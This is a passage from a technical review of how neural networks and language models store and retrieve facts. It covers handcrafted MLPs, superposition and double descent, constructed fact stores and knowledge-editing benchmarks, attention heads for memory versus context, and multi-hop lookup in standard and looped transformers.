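For "Peyton Manning", neurons 1, 3 and 5 receive both names and compute ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The other three receive neither name and output 0. The total is three votes, so the network accepts the pair. For "Peyton Ruth", only neurons 1 and 3 receive both names. Neuron 5 receives only "Peyton" and neuron 2 only "Ruth", so each computes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The total is two votes, so the network rejects the pair.

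The number of votes equals the number of digits on which the two names' codes agree, and only an athlete's own names agree on all three. Of the 56 possible wrong pairs, 24 get two votes and miss the threshold by half a vote, while eight, such as "Babe Jordan", get none. With four athletes this design needs four neurons and so saves none, but each doubling of the number of athletes adds only one digit, which takes two more neurons. Twelve neurons are enough for 64 athletes, with a threshold of 5.5 votes.

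Deleting neuron 1 leaves Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning and Lionel Messi with two votes each, so the network no longer recognises them. It still recognises the other four athletes, because recognising them doesn't depend on that neuron. No neuron is used for only one athlete, so deleting a neuron cannot remove just one fact.

However, setting a single weight to zero can remove a fact. Without the weight from "Peyton" to neuron 1, Peyton Manning has two votes left, and the network loses the fact about him. It keeps the facts about the other athletes because nobody else on the list is called Peyton. Of the network's 48 nonzero input weights, each athlete has six that no other athlete uses.

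The biases, the ReLU, the votes and the threshold are shared by all eight facts, and damage to them has a different effect. If the bias of neuron 1 changes from −1 to 0, the network still recognises all eight athletes, but it also accepts 16 of the 56 wrong pairs, including "Peyton Ruth". The input weights can reasonably be called this network's memory, and the shared parts its operation. The memory can also be replaced. Swapping the input weights of "Ruth" and "Manning", with everything else fixed, makes the network accept "Peyton Ruth" and "Babe Manning" and reject the two real athletes.

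This network therefore separates its facts by location in its weights, even though they all share neurons. The separation depends on two convenient features of the task, the first being that each name occurs in only one pair. Suppose the network also had to accept "Peyton Jordan". With one code per name, "Peyton" would have to match both "Manning" and "Jordan", and "Jordan" would have to match "Michael". All four names would then have the same code, and the network would wrongly accept "Michael Manning". Three extra neurons, connected only to "Peyton" and "Jordan", would solve the problem and give the new athlete some weights used for no other athlete.

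The small network is also convenient because each name has its own input line. In a language model, names reach an MLP layer as overlapping directions in the residual stream, so no single weight connects "Peyton" to a neuron. To make neuron 1 ignore Peyton, an editor has to subtract Peyton's direction from the neuron's whole row of input weights. If another athlete uses neuron 1 and has a first name whose cosine with "Peyton" is 0.1, that athlete's total falls from 3 votes to 2.9, which does no harm. But six edits that each lower the total by 0.1 bring it to 2.4, and the network loses an athlete whom nobody meant to delete. The editor could avoid this by subtracting a vector at right angles to every other name, but such a vector generally doesn't exist if there are more names than dimensions.

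### Two neurons for any number of athletes

The same task has a solution with only two neurons. Each first name gets its own number, and the matching last name gets the negative of that number. For example, "Babe" gets +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" gets +2 and "Manning" −2. If s is the sum of the two numbers, one neuron computes ReLU(s) and the other computes ReLU(−s). The network rejects the pair if either output is positive. "Peyton Manning" gives s = 0, so both outputs are zero and the network accepts the pair. "Peyton Ruth" gives s = 1, so the first neuron's output is positive and the network rejects the pair.

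This works for any number of athletes, as long as no name appears in two pairs and the weights are precise enough. A thousand athletes need a thousand different values, or about ten bits per weight. The design therefore saves neurons by storing more in each weight.

Here the network uses both neurons for every athlete. Deleting one neuron makes it accept half of the wrong pairs, but it still accepts all the correct ones. Setting both of Peyton's weights to zero gives "Peyton Manning" a sum of −2, and the network then rejects that pair but still accepts the other correct ones. Facts can therefore be deleted one at a time even when they share all their neurons.

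All the athletes produce the same activations in this network, two zeros, so a later layer could not use them to look up an athlete's sport. In the six-neuron network, each athlete produces a different pattern of active neurons, and a later layer could read the sport from it.

A six-neuron network trained on the same task combined the two methods. A couple of its neurons raised the output for real athletes, and others formed pairs that lowered it for mismatched names. Most of its neurons therefore did not use pure superposition, although storing eight facts in six neurons might have suggested that they would. The researchers had not anticipated the second method, and built the two-neuron version by hand only after seeing it. Trained networks with two neurons also reached that version reliably if their output weights started out negative. Otherwise they needed extra noise or an unusual learning-rate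 schedule. Random changes of about 10% to all the weights caused errors, which further training repaired.

### Stored examples and stored features

The designers of both handcrafted networks chose to store arbitrary facts in them. When a network learns from data instead, the amount of data can affect whether it stores particular examples or general features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, an early study of toy models at the AI company Anthropic. They suspected that memorised examples were ideal for superposition because only one is present at a time, so they can't interfere with one another.

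The network was trained to compress an input with 10,000 features into two dimensions and reconstruct it with a ReLU. Each feature was zero 99.9% of the time, so an input had about ten active features. The number of training examples varied between experiments, and the network trained on the same examples repeatedly.

With few examples, the directions of the features looked disordered, but the examples formed a regular polygon in the two-dimensional space, with one at each corner. The network had stored the examples in superposition. With many examples, it represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. With intermediate numbers of examples, neither arrangement was clear, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell again. Researchers call this pattern double descent, and it is surprising because more data should normally help.

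The independent researcher Adam Jermyn replicated these three regimes, but his intermediate regime ran from about 100 to about 20,000 examples, compared with about 700 to about 5,000 in the original. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, also found double descent with a tenth as many features and in several other settings (*More findings on memorization and double descent*).

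Jermyn also tested what determines the point at which a network begins to learn general features. Penalising large weights more strongly did not shift this point, but changing how rare the features were did. The switch came when each feature appeared about ten times in the training set. This pattern was less clear in networks with more than two dimensions.

His last experiment is the most relevant to memory and computation. He repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example as its own direction alongside four general features, and dropped the fifth feature. A memorised example and general features can therefore share the same small space and compete for room in it.

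If these five directions form a regular pentagon, projecting out the memorised example removes about 10% of the squared length of two of the four general features and 65% of that of the other two, so separation by direction is poor. Editing the weights should work better, because the example consists of about ten features, each with its own input weights, and the network does not otherwise use most of these features. Setting their weights to zero should erase the example without affecting the general features, unless the example contains one of them. As in the six-neuron network, this relies on inputs that do not overlap.

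Henighan and colleagues expected their account of memorisation to be too simple for real models. Their task also involves only copying the input to the output, so "general" here refers to features, not to skills such as grammar or inference.

### Building an MLP that stores a given list

A team at Stanford and two other universities has gone further and written down the weights of MLPs that store thousands of facts. In their work a fact links a key, such as a book title, to a value, such as its author. Both are vectors. If the value for key kᵢ is v_f(i), an MLP g stores the list when

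g(kᵢ) · v_f(i) > g(kᵢ) · vⱼ for every key i and every other value vⱼ.

This means the correct value always gets the highest score, just as a language model's most likely next token does. The margin is the difference between the correct value's score and a competing value's score.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, build an MLP that stores facts as pairs of keys and values. They first compress every value vector into a short code with a random matrix. The code's length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of values, because the decoded vector only has to score higher with the correct value than with any other, not match it exactly. They then choose half of the hidden layer's input weights at random and solve a system of linear equations for the other half, so that the layer maps each key to the code of its value.

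If the layer is wide enough, the equations have a solution for almost any set of keys, whatever their codes. It is therefore always possible to change the weights so that one key gets a new code and all the other keys keep exactly the codes they had. This change usually alters nearly every weight that the equations determine. Unlike the athletes in the six-neuron network, the facts don't have weights of their own, but each fact can be changed separately by moving the weights in a particular direction in weight space.

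The second version of the construction makes this easier to see. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, pass a key x through two random matrices A and G and multiply the results entry by entry, which gives a vector φ(x). The output matrix is then a sum over facts, and the MLP computes

g(x) = Σᵢ v_f(i) (φ(kᵢ) · φ(x)) ≈ Σᵢ v_f(i) (kᵢ · x)².

Adding up products of paired items in this way is known as Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. When x is one of the stored keys, its own value enters the sum with a weight of about 1, and every other value enters with a weight equal to the squared cosine between its key and x. For random keys in 128 dimensions, this weight averages about 0.008. The layer recalls the fact as long as the total of these small contributions stays within the margin. Although all the facts share all the output weights, subtracting one fact's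 term from the sum deletes that fact and its interference with the others.

The number of weights that the construction needs grows as F log F for F facts, if the keys and values point in random directions. No design with a fixed number of bits per weight can have slower growth, by the same counting argument that Adler and Shavit use. The 2025 construction also reaches this rate, and in tests it needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than an earlier one by Nichani, Lee and Bietti. It still needed about 20 times as many as an MLP that learned the same facts by ordinary training. The best version of the 2026 construction needs 6 to 10 times as many as a trained MLP.

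Ordinary training thus packs facts better than any of these designs, and the designs don't show how it does so. Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP is equal to a Hebbian memory once one corrects for correlations among its hidden activations, provided the chosen examples are varied enough. But the "facts" in this theorem are whatever outputs the MLP gives for those examples, so the theorem, like the key-value formula of Geva and colleagues, is not evidence that a particular layer is a memory.

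### Exchanging the facts in a transformer

An MLP that stores facts is useful to a transformer only if the attention layer can query it. Attention never delivers a key exactly, because it mixes in a little of the surrounding text. Garcia and colleagues found that an MLP could return the correct fact for every exact key and still fail inside a transformer, until its margins were well above zero. Dugan and colleagues had found that rescaling the vectors in a certain way let an MLP store more facts, but also made its output more sensitive to small changes in the input, and transformers retrieved fewer of the facts it stored.

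Both teams tested whether a transformer uses its fact store by replacing the store. They put an MLP with one list of facts into a one-layer transformer, froze the MLP, and trained the attention layer around it. The transformer had to find a key among meaningless tokens and output its value. The teams then swapped in an MLP with a different list and, without further training, measured accuracy on the new facts, which they call fact-adaptive accuracy. This directly tests whether memory is separate from computation, because a transformer that had memorised the first list in its attention weights would fail.

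Suitably modified transformers passed, with accuracy above 99% in the 2025 study and 100% in the 2026 study. Dugan and colleagues gave the MLP the same key and value vectors as the transformer, removed the residual connections, froze the normalisation step before the MLP, and fixed two of the attention layer's matrices so that they passed vectors through unchanged. According to Garcia and colleagues, it is necessary to cut the residual connection after attention and to fix the same two matrices. Both changes limit what the attention layer can learn.

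Garcia and colleagues also measured how many facts a transformer could learn when it only had to answer correctly for the original list. With the same number of MLP weights, it learned two to eight times as many facts as under the swap test. Part of this gap may come from the pass mark, which was 99% instead of the swap test's 100%. The team suggests that the attention layer was also helping to store the list. If so, the clean separation of memory from computation in these transformers comes from their design, and training makes it less clean where the design allows.

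The most realistic experiment used 16,384 book-author pairs, each stated in sixteen differently worded sentences. The fact store had 512 hidden neurons, or 32 facts per neuron and about 24 weights per fact. A small second module, trained along with the attention layer, was meant to handle the wording of the sentences. Garcia and colleagues then gave 10% of the books new authors and replaced the fact store with a new MLP trained on the whole revised list.

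They compared this with three methods that edit an existing MLP. ROME makes a separate small change to the output weights for each fact, MEMIT makes one joint change for many facts, and AlphaEdit is designed to keep its changes out of the directions that other facts use. The score in the table is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the edited facts, on the edited facts in new wording, and on the facts that should have stayed the same. The last column is the ratio of the perplexity on all other words after the edit to the perplexity before it, so 1 means no change. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts those words.

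| Method | Edited facts | Edited, reworded | Unedited facts | Score | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swap | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 | 1.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2.41 |

ROME inserted most of the new authors but destroyed almost all the old ones, while MEMIT preserved the old authors but changed almost nothing. The paper's introduction gives about 30% as the lowest score of the earlier methods, which does not match these results. When only 2% of the facts changed, AlphaEdit scored 0.924 and MEMIT 0.729, so editing gets harder as the number of edits grows. The difficulty also seems to depend on how full the store is. In a constructed MLP with twice as many neurons, the best of the three methods reached 0.847 when 10% of the facts changed, although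 that MLP's weights were also produced differently.

The comparison favours the swap, because training the new MLP requires the complete list of facts, and nobody has such a list for a language model. But the experiment does show that facts can be thoroughly mixed together inside a store while the store as a whole stays separate from the rest of the network. The first two premises of the argument against a boundary are plausible for this MLP, which stores far more facts than it has neurons. The conclusion doesn't follow, though, because general operations do not run through the MLP.

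Replacing the MLP also requires a common format between it and the rest of the transformer. An MLP trained only to give the right author the highest score was 100% accurate on its own but only about 90% accurate inside the transformer. Training it to output the author's full vector solved this. In a language model, no designer enforces such a format between layers.

The synthetic facts differ from real knowledge in ways that make separation easier. Every title and every author is a single token, every book has one author, and no author has two books. Real names span several tokens, and facts about the same person are often correlated. The language around the synthetic facts consists of a few sentence templates, so the test provides little evidence about whether grammar or arithmetic would survive a swap. It also can't show where a language model trained on ordinary text stores its facts,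 or whether it stores them in one place.

A one-layer transformer also has no later layer to operate on the retrieved fact. The network can name a book's new author, but researchers can't test whether it reasons from the new fact by asking which language that author wrote in. Garcia and colleagues list multi-step recall as a subject for further work.

### Attention heads that recall and copy

Both teams fixed the two attention matrices that determine what a head writes into the residual stream. In an ordinary language model these matrices are trained, so heads can help recall facts as well as move information. Earlier researchers had divided heads into "memory heads", which support an answer stored in the model, and "context heads", which support an answer in the text. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this division by making the two answers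 disagree.

One experiment tested Gemma-2b on prompts about the capitals of countries. In the simple version, the prompt named a wrong capital in one sentence, then repeated that sentence but stopped before the capital's name. In the harder version, a paragraph of coherent but false evidence supported the wrong capital. The experiment measured how switching off each attention head, one at a time, changed the probabilities of the correct and wrong capitals.

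Li and colleagues picked out the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the wrong capital in the single-sentence version. Removing two of them had the opposite effect in the paragraph version. For example, removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the wrong capital by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. The probability of the true capital moved in the opposite direction each time. This head therefore can't be labelled as serving only memory or only context. Li and colleagues also analyse a simplified setting theoretically and find that standard training there encourages heads that contribute to both.

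The effects of switching off several heads weren't additive either. With the false paragraph, the model gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and the best three to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that removing early heads changes the input to later ones, and therefore what they do.

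Some heads were more consistent, and Li and colleagues developed a method that uses only four example questions to select heads whose effect has the same sign in every type of conflict. The method runs the model once to record these heads' outputs, then again with scaled copies of those outputs added. This could make models give the remembered answer in most cases, even when the context contained a persuasive false paragraph. The influence of memory and context can be partly adjusted, even though the heads do not divide cleanly between the two.

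Li and colleagues call their finding a superposition of memory and context, but they use "superposition" more loosely than the literature on features does. They show that a single attention head can contribute to both, which is evidence against separate heads handling memory and context. However, a head's output is a vector with many dimensions, so it could carry a remembered answer and a copied one along different directions. Switching off the whole head removes both answers, so the experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which the two overlap.

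## How trained language models look up facts

Unlike someone who builds a fact store by hand, researchers studying a model that learned from ordinary text don't know in advance which weights hold the facts, and have to find them by working backwards from the model's answers. In 2023 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind did this for one kind of fact, the sports that athletes play. The team used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could name the right sport for a large number of athletes.

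### Athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B

The team used prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by one completed example about golf. They collected 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport the model predicted correctly with a probability above 50%. The threshold was meant to limit lucky guesses, since a model choosing randomly among the three sports would be right about a third of the time for athletes it didn't know.

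The team tested which parts of the model produced the answer by replacing one part's activations at a time with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. They changed only the path from that part to the output, and measured how far the answer shifted. Few parts mattered much, and the most important was an attention head in layer 16 that attends to the last token of the athlete's name. The information this head copies from that token pushes the output directly toward the correct sport, so the token must already encode the sport. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear readout, calculated from this head's weights and the output weights for the three sports, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

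Applied to earlier layers, the same readout found the correct sport for about 90% of the athletes by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. The text before the name made little difference, since the model also encoded the sport when given only the name. The attention heads from layer 2 onwards didn't matter much either. Without the earlier text and these heads, the readout was still up to 94% accurate, or 85% if the lookup had to finish by layer 6.

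The lookup therefore has three stages. Attention in layers 0 and 1 (counting from zero) brings the earlier parts of the name to its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector that encodes the sport along a readable direction. The head in layer 16 then helps move the sport to the end of the prompt. If a name has just two tokens, the first stage does little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the last name. The five MLP layers, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, must compute the sport from this sum. As an isolated network, they did so with 86% accuracy.

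### Inside the five layers

The simplest mechanism that Google DeepMind considered resembles the handcrafted network that recognises eight athletes with six neurons. Each neuron would compute an AND directly from the names of its own group of athletes, and add everything the model knows about them to the residual stream. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan". But each athlete would activate a different set of neurons, and the outputs of that set would reinforce one another on the correct facts and largely cancel elsewhere. The team called this single-step detokenization and tested three of its predictions.

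If every neuron worked directly from the names, no MLP layer would need the output of another. The team tested this by cutting the connections between pairs of layers, replacing what one passed to the other with its average value. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the cut connection started at layer 2. This alone is weak evidence against the idea, because layer 2 might only change the names' vectors in some fixed way that the later layers rely on.

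The mechanism also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, because recognising the name is the same step each time. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, set one neuron at a time to its average value, and measured how much this worsened each answer. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only moderate correlation was between the effects on the year he entered professional basketball and the year of an Olympic Games he played in.

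The third test measured how much of the AND each neuron computes by itself. For a neuron with average activation E, the team calculated

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other last name) + E(other first and last name).

This measure is 0 for a neuron that only adds up its inputs from the two names, 1 for a perfect AND, and −1 for a neuron that responds to either name. The team compared its value before and after each neuron's nonlinearity to distinguish neurons that compute an AND from neurons that pass on an AND from an earlier layer. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the total effect came from neurons that computed the AND themselves and sent it straight to the head in layer 16, so most of the effect involved at least one intermediate step. The team acknowledged that this test required many subjective choices, though the result seemed robust to those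 choices.

After rejecting the single-step mechanism, the team considered a two-step one. The early layers would scramble each name so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer resemble each other, and the later layers would look up the scrambled code. Scrambling would help when swapping the surnames of two athletes in one sport gives the names of two athletes in another, because no neuron that works on a plain sum of first name and surname can respond to both original pairs and ignore both swapped ones.

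The layers scramble names to some extent. If a layer only added separate contributions from the first and last names, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. On a scale where 0% is this equality and 100% is treating the swapped names like arbitrary unknown ones, the trained layers scored about 60% to 70%, and layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 20% to 40%.

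But the sport could be partly read before the lookup began, which pure scrambling would not allow. The team trained a new readout at each layer on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest. Even on the initial sum of names, the readout was right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. This fits a process that starts with a rough estimate of the sport and refines it, so the lookup may have meaningful intermediate states after all.

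Accuracy rose most noticeably between layers 4 and 5, partly because of a single neuron in layer 5. This neuron responds more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Setting it to its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a signal already in its input, but it still separated the two groups 83% of the time with the known sport directions removed from that input. It is also polysemantic. On Wikipedia text, it responded to the "External" in "External Links" and the "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

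### A boundary around the lookup

The team could not assign the lookup to particular neurons or to one layer, but it could specify the input and output of the five layers involved. The input is a sum of name vectors, and the output is a vector with directions for attributes such as "plays basketball". The rest of the model needs only the output, so the team recommended treating the early layers as a black box, as researchers do with the table that turns each token into a vector, and studying how later layers use the result.

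This boundary separates stages of processing. It doesn't reserve any weights for memory alone, because MLP layers 2 to 6 run at every token. The experiment covers only what they do at the end of an athlete's name, where they have little to do except retrieve facts, since the early layers are largely insensitive to the preceding text. At a verb or a comma, the same weights must do something else, and the team did not test which neurons that involves.

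The experiment also tested too few facts to show that lookups need to share neurons. It covered 1,500 facts and 50,000 neurons, although the team expected the model to know more than 50,000 facts in total.

The team essentially gave up on explaining the mechanism after six or seven months of full-time work. In a later review, one team member still thought the idea was good but considered the results fairly negative. The reviewer valued the project mainly as a reason to move away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models, and noted that few others had built on it.

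### Several mechanisms that add up

To answer a question, a model must select the right attribute from those it has stored about a subject. The Colosseum is in both Rome and Italy, for example, so the model has to pick Italy if the prompt ends with "is in the country of". In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) measured how much each attention head directly raised the score of each possible answer, and which words in the prompt this contribution came from.

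Researchers found four mechanisms that help a model complete a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads read from "country" and raise the scores of many countries, such as Italy and Spain. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the correct one. Italy scores highest because all four mechanisms raise its score, even if none of them would reliably produce the answer alone.

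Chughtai and colleagues give a simpler example, a network that checks whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only if both conditions hold, so this is again an AND. In fact lookup, the AND selects an answer that fits both the subject and the question.

Subject heads are less selective than a database, which returns the entry that the user requests. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head raises the score of "basketball". The question affects the answer mainly through the other mechanisms, which raise the scores of countries. Relation heads hardly depend on the subject. Replacing the outputs of the strongest relation heads with their outputs for other subjects did not reduce average performance.

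These results come from a small handwritten set of facts, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

This makes it harder to say which components belong to memory. The subject heads pass on stored attributes of the Colosseum, but the relation heads and the final MLP layers also use knowledge of which words are names of countries. Deleting a fact would mean dealing with several contributions, since removing one might leave the others strong enough to produce the answer. But contributions that add up are easier to measure and subtract separately than ones that depend on each other.

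Chughtai and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for why models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The lookup starts from the tokens of A and ends by raising the score of B, and none of its steps run backwards. Unlike a printed table, which a reader can search by either column, this kind of memory is tied to the way the model uses it.

### Facts that lie too early

Whether a model can use a fact in a longer inference also depends on which layers store it. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity and each lookup a hop. If the model can write out its reasoning, it writes "John Lennon" and then looks up his spouse in a new pass that starts at the first layer. If it has to answer immediately, both lookups must happen in a single pass.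 For example, if layers 2 to 6 store the fact about Lennon's spouse but the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 9, the computation has already passed the layers it needs.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this pattern in 82,020 two-hop questions. For each model, they discarded questions that it could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". They then copied the model's internal vectors into another prompt to make the model describe the entity each vector encoded. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first appeared at the end of "Imagine" (or its equivalent in other questions), and the average layer at which the final answer first appeared at the end of the question. For every wrongly answered question in the table, the model knew both facts separately.

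| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, question answered correctly | Bridge entity, question answered wrongly | Final answer, question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

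In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer. In four of the six models, it appeared later in failed questions than in correctly answered ones, which fits the explanation that the first hop finished too late. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions. Even in correctly answered questions, the method found the bridge entity only 46% to 75% of the time.

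To test the explanation more directly, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer, and let the model continue. This gives the model a second pass through the layers that may hold the missing fact. For up to 66% of the failed questions, the model then gave the right answer with at least one pair of layers. Someone who didn't already know the answer wouldn't know which pair to use, so they could not expect the same improvement.

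A model could get around the problem by storing each fact twice, once in early layers and once in later ones. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) measured how many two-hop answers transformers of different sizes could learn. The results fitted the hypothesis that a model needs two copies of each fact to answer without written reasoning, and only one copy to answer with it. But probes trained to look for evidence of this inside the models found none. If the hypothesis is right, an arbitrary ten-bit fact would take up the capacity of about ten weights instead of five.

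The format of a retrieved fact could also be a problem when the model needs that fact for a second lookup. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses the example of a model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The first sentence trains the model to produce Hay as an output, and the second trains it to start from Hay as an input. A vector that helps produce the word "Hay" may be useless as the key for another lookup.

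In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed both problems in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact by itself, but its two-hop questions used only 95% of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact was in this 95%, and eventually made progress even if the first was not. When the second fact was in the other 5%, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, although the model could recall that fact in isolation.

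This happened because the upper layers never had to learn to look up facts that appeared only on their own. For a single fact, the lower layers had found the answer by layer 5, and the remaining layers only converted it into an output, a conversion that a linear map could imitate almost perfectly. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, because the model doesn't find the bridge entity until layer 5.

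Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies, and both substantially improved accuracy. The first was to train the upper layers further on the neglected facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens. The second was to use a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. Theirs ran one set of four layers twice, so every fact was available on both passes. It correctly answered 97% of the questions in which only the second fact was among the neglected 5%, and 84% of those in which both facts were. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, it correctly answered 79% and 66%.

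Looping also changed the format of the model's internal vectors. The cosine similarity between the internal vector for a bridge entity and the vector for the same entity as an input, measured four layers earlier, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model. Garcia and colleagues had to train their fact store to output an author's full vector before the rest of the transformer could use it reliably. Sharing weights between the two passes produces a common format without that requirement, because the same layers have to read both vectors.

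### How far depth explains the failures

Other studies of looped models support part of this explanation. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that these models can combine facts that were never combined in training, and that extra passes let them follow longer chains than those in training, although too many passes worsen predictions. But access to the same facts on every pass is not always enough. *DiscoLoop* (2026) notes that ordinary looped transformers can still generalise imperfectly to facts that appeared only on their own in training. Its own design, which feeds discrete embeddings back into the model along with the hidden state, achieved near-perfect accuracy on artificial tasks.

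Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, measured how much of an invented biography they could read from a model at each depth. In a model with eight passes, trained on facts about 20,000 people, 95% of the information that was readable at the end was already readable after about half the passes. With 100,000 people, reaching 95% took 84% of the passes, even though the model ended up with almost the same information about each person. In ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, facts became readable even later. Half of the information became readable only after 65% of the layers for 20,000 people, and after 92% for 100,000.

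This suggests that a model with more facts has fewer layers left to use them. But the delay depends on how the model was trained. When Massoli and colleagues required a correct answer after every pass, nearly all the information was readable after the first one. Ordinary training rewards only the final output, so a model gains nothing from having a fact ready early unless a later step needs it.

The same researchers also tested whether a looped model uses the intermediate entities it retrieves. In a small model that followed chains of up to ten invented facts, they replaced only the part of the internal vector that encoded the current entity, at a single position. The later entities in the chain and the final answer could then change to match the new entity. When the replacement encoded the same entity but came from a question that had reached it through a different relation, the answer stayed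 the same in over 99.5% of cases. The later steps therefore depend on which entity the model retrieved, and hardly at all on the relation that led to it. The result of a lookup has its own directions in the vector, so an experimenter can replace it without disturbing the operation that follows. The stored facts can't be separated from the operation in this way, because both still use the same layers.

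In language models trained on ordinary text, the order of the steps is less clear. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied the same decoding method as Biran and colleagues to questions that the model GPT-J answered correctly. For two-hop questions, the bridge entity and the answer became readable at the end of the question in nearly the same layer on average (7.8 and 8.4). For three-hop questions, the answer appeared around layer 5, before the two bridge entities, which appeared around layers 10 and 11. This order is hard to reconcile with a model that completes one lookup before starting the next.

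The model may sometimes skip the intermediate steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discuss questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together in its training text and guess the answer from that. They therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training, because a correct answer to such a question would not show that the model had combined two facts.

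The depth of stored facts also can't explain failures when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, with seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last was the question. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. They were right about 50% of the time, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Such models evidently have difficulty connecting two facts within one pass even if they don't have to retrieve either fact from their weights.

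Larger models do better on multi-hop questions. In January 2026, Redwood Research published results on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", which models had to answer without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. These scores don't show whether larger models store more facts twice, find the bridge entity earlier, or simply have more layers left after the first hop.

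### Specialization in newer models

Hong and colleagues, whose deletion test found more specialization in stronger models, also compared models of different sizes. Across five Qwen1.5 models, the specialization score rose from 0.019 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.184 at 14 billion. In Gemma 2, it rose from 0.057 at 2 billion parameters to 0.138 at 9 billion.

More recent models often scored higher too, perhaps more because they were trained longer than because of anything new in their design. When Hong and colleagues followed one model, OLMo 2 7B, through its training, its accuracy on the topics began to rise noticeably after about 300,000 steps, but its specialization stayed below 0.1 until after step 510,000 and increased mainly between steps 610,000 and 910,000. In the two models they tested for this, topics with more Wikipedia readers, which are probably more common in training text,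 were also more specialized. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show whether the trend has continued.

Hong and colleagues also tried to show that specialization improves performance. They trained LLaMA 2 7B further on ten topics. Accuracy rose from 60% to 67% when they changed only the output weights of the neurons that responded most to those topics, and to 63% when they changed the output weights of all MLP neurons. It fell to 58% when they changed those of an equal number of random neurons. In Qwen2 7B, the same targeted training raised accuracy from 72% to 77%, but specialization rose only from 0.124 to 0.133, which is less than the reported uncertainty of 0.03. The experiment therefore suggests that it helps to add knowledge where related knowledge is already stored, but it is weaker evidence that greater specialization caused the improvement.

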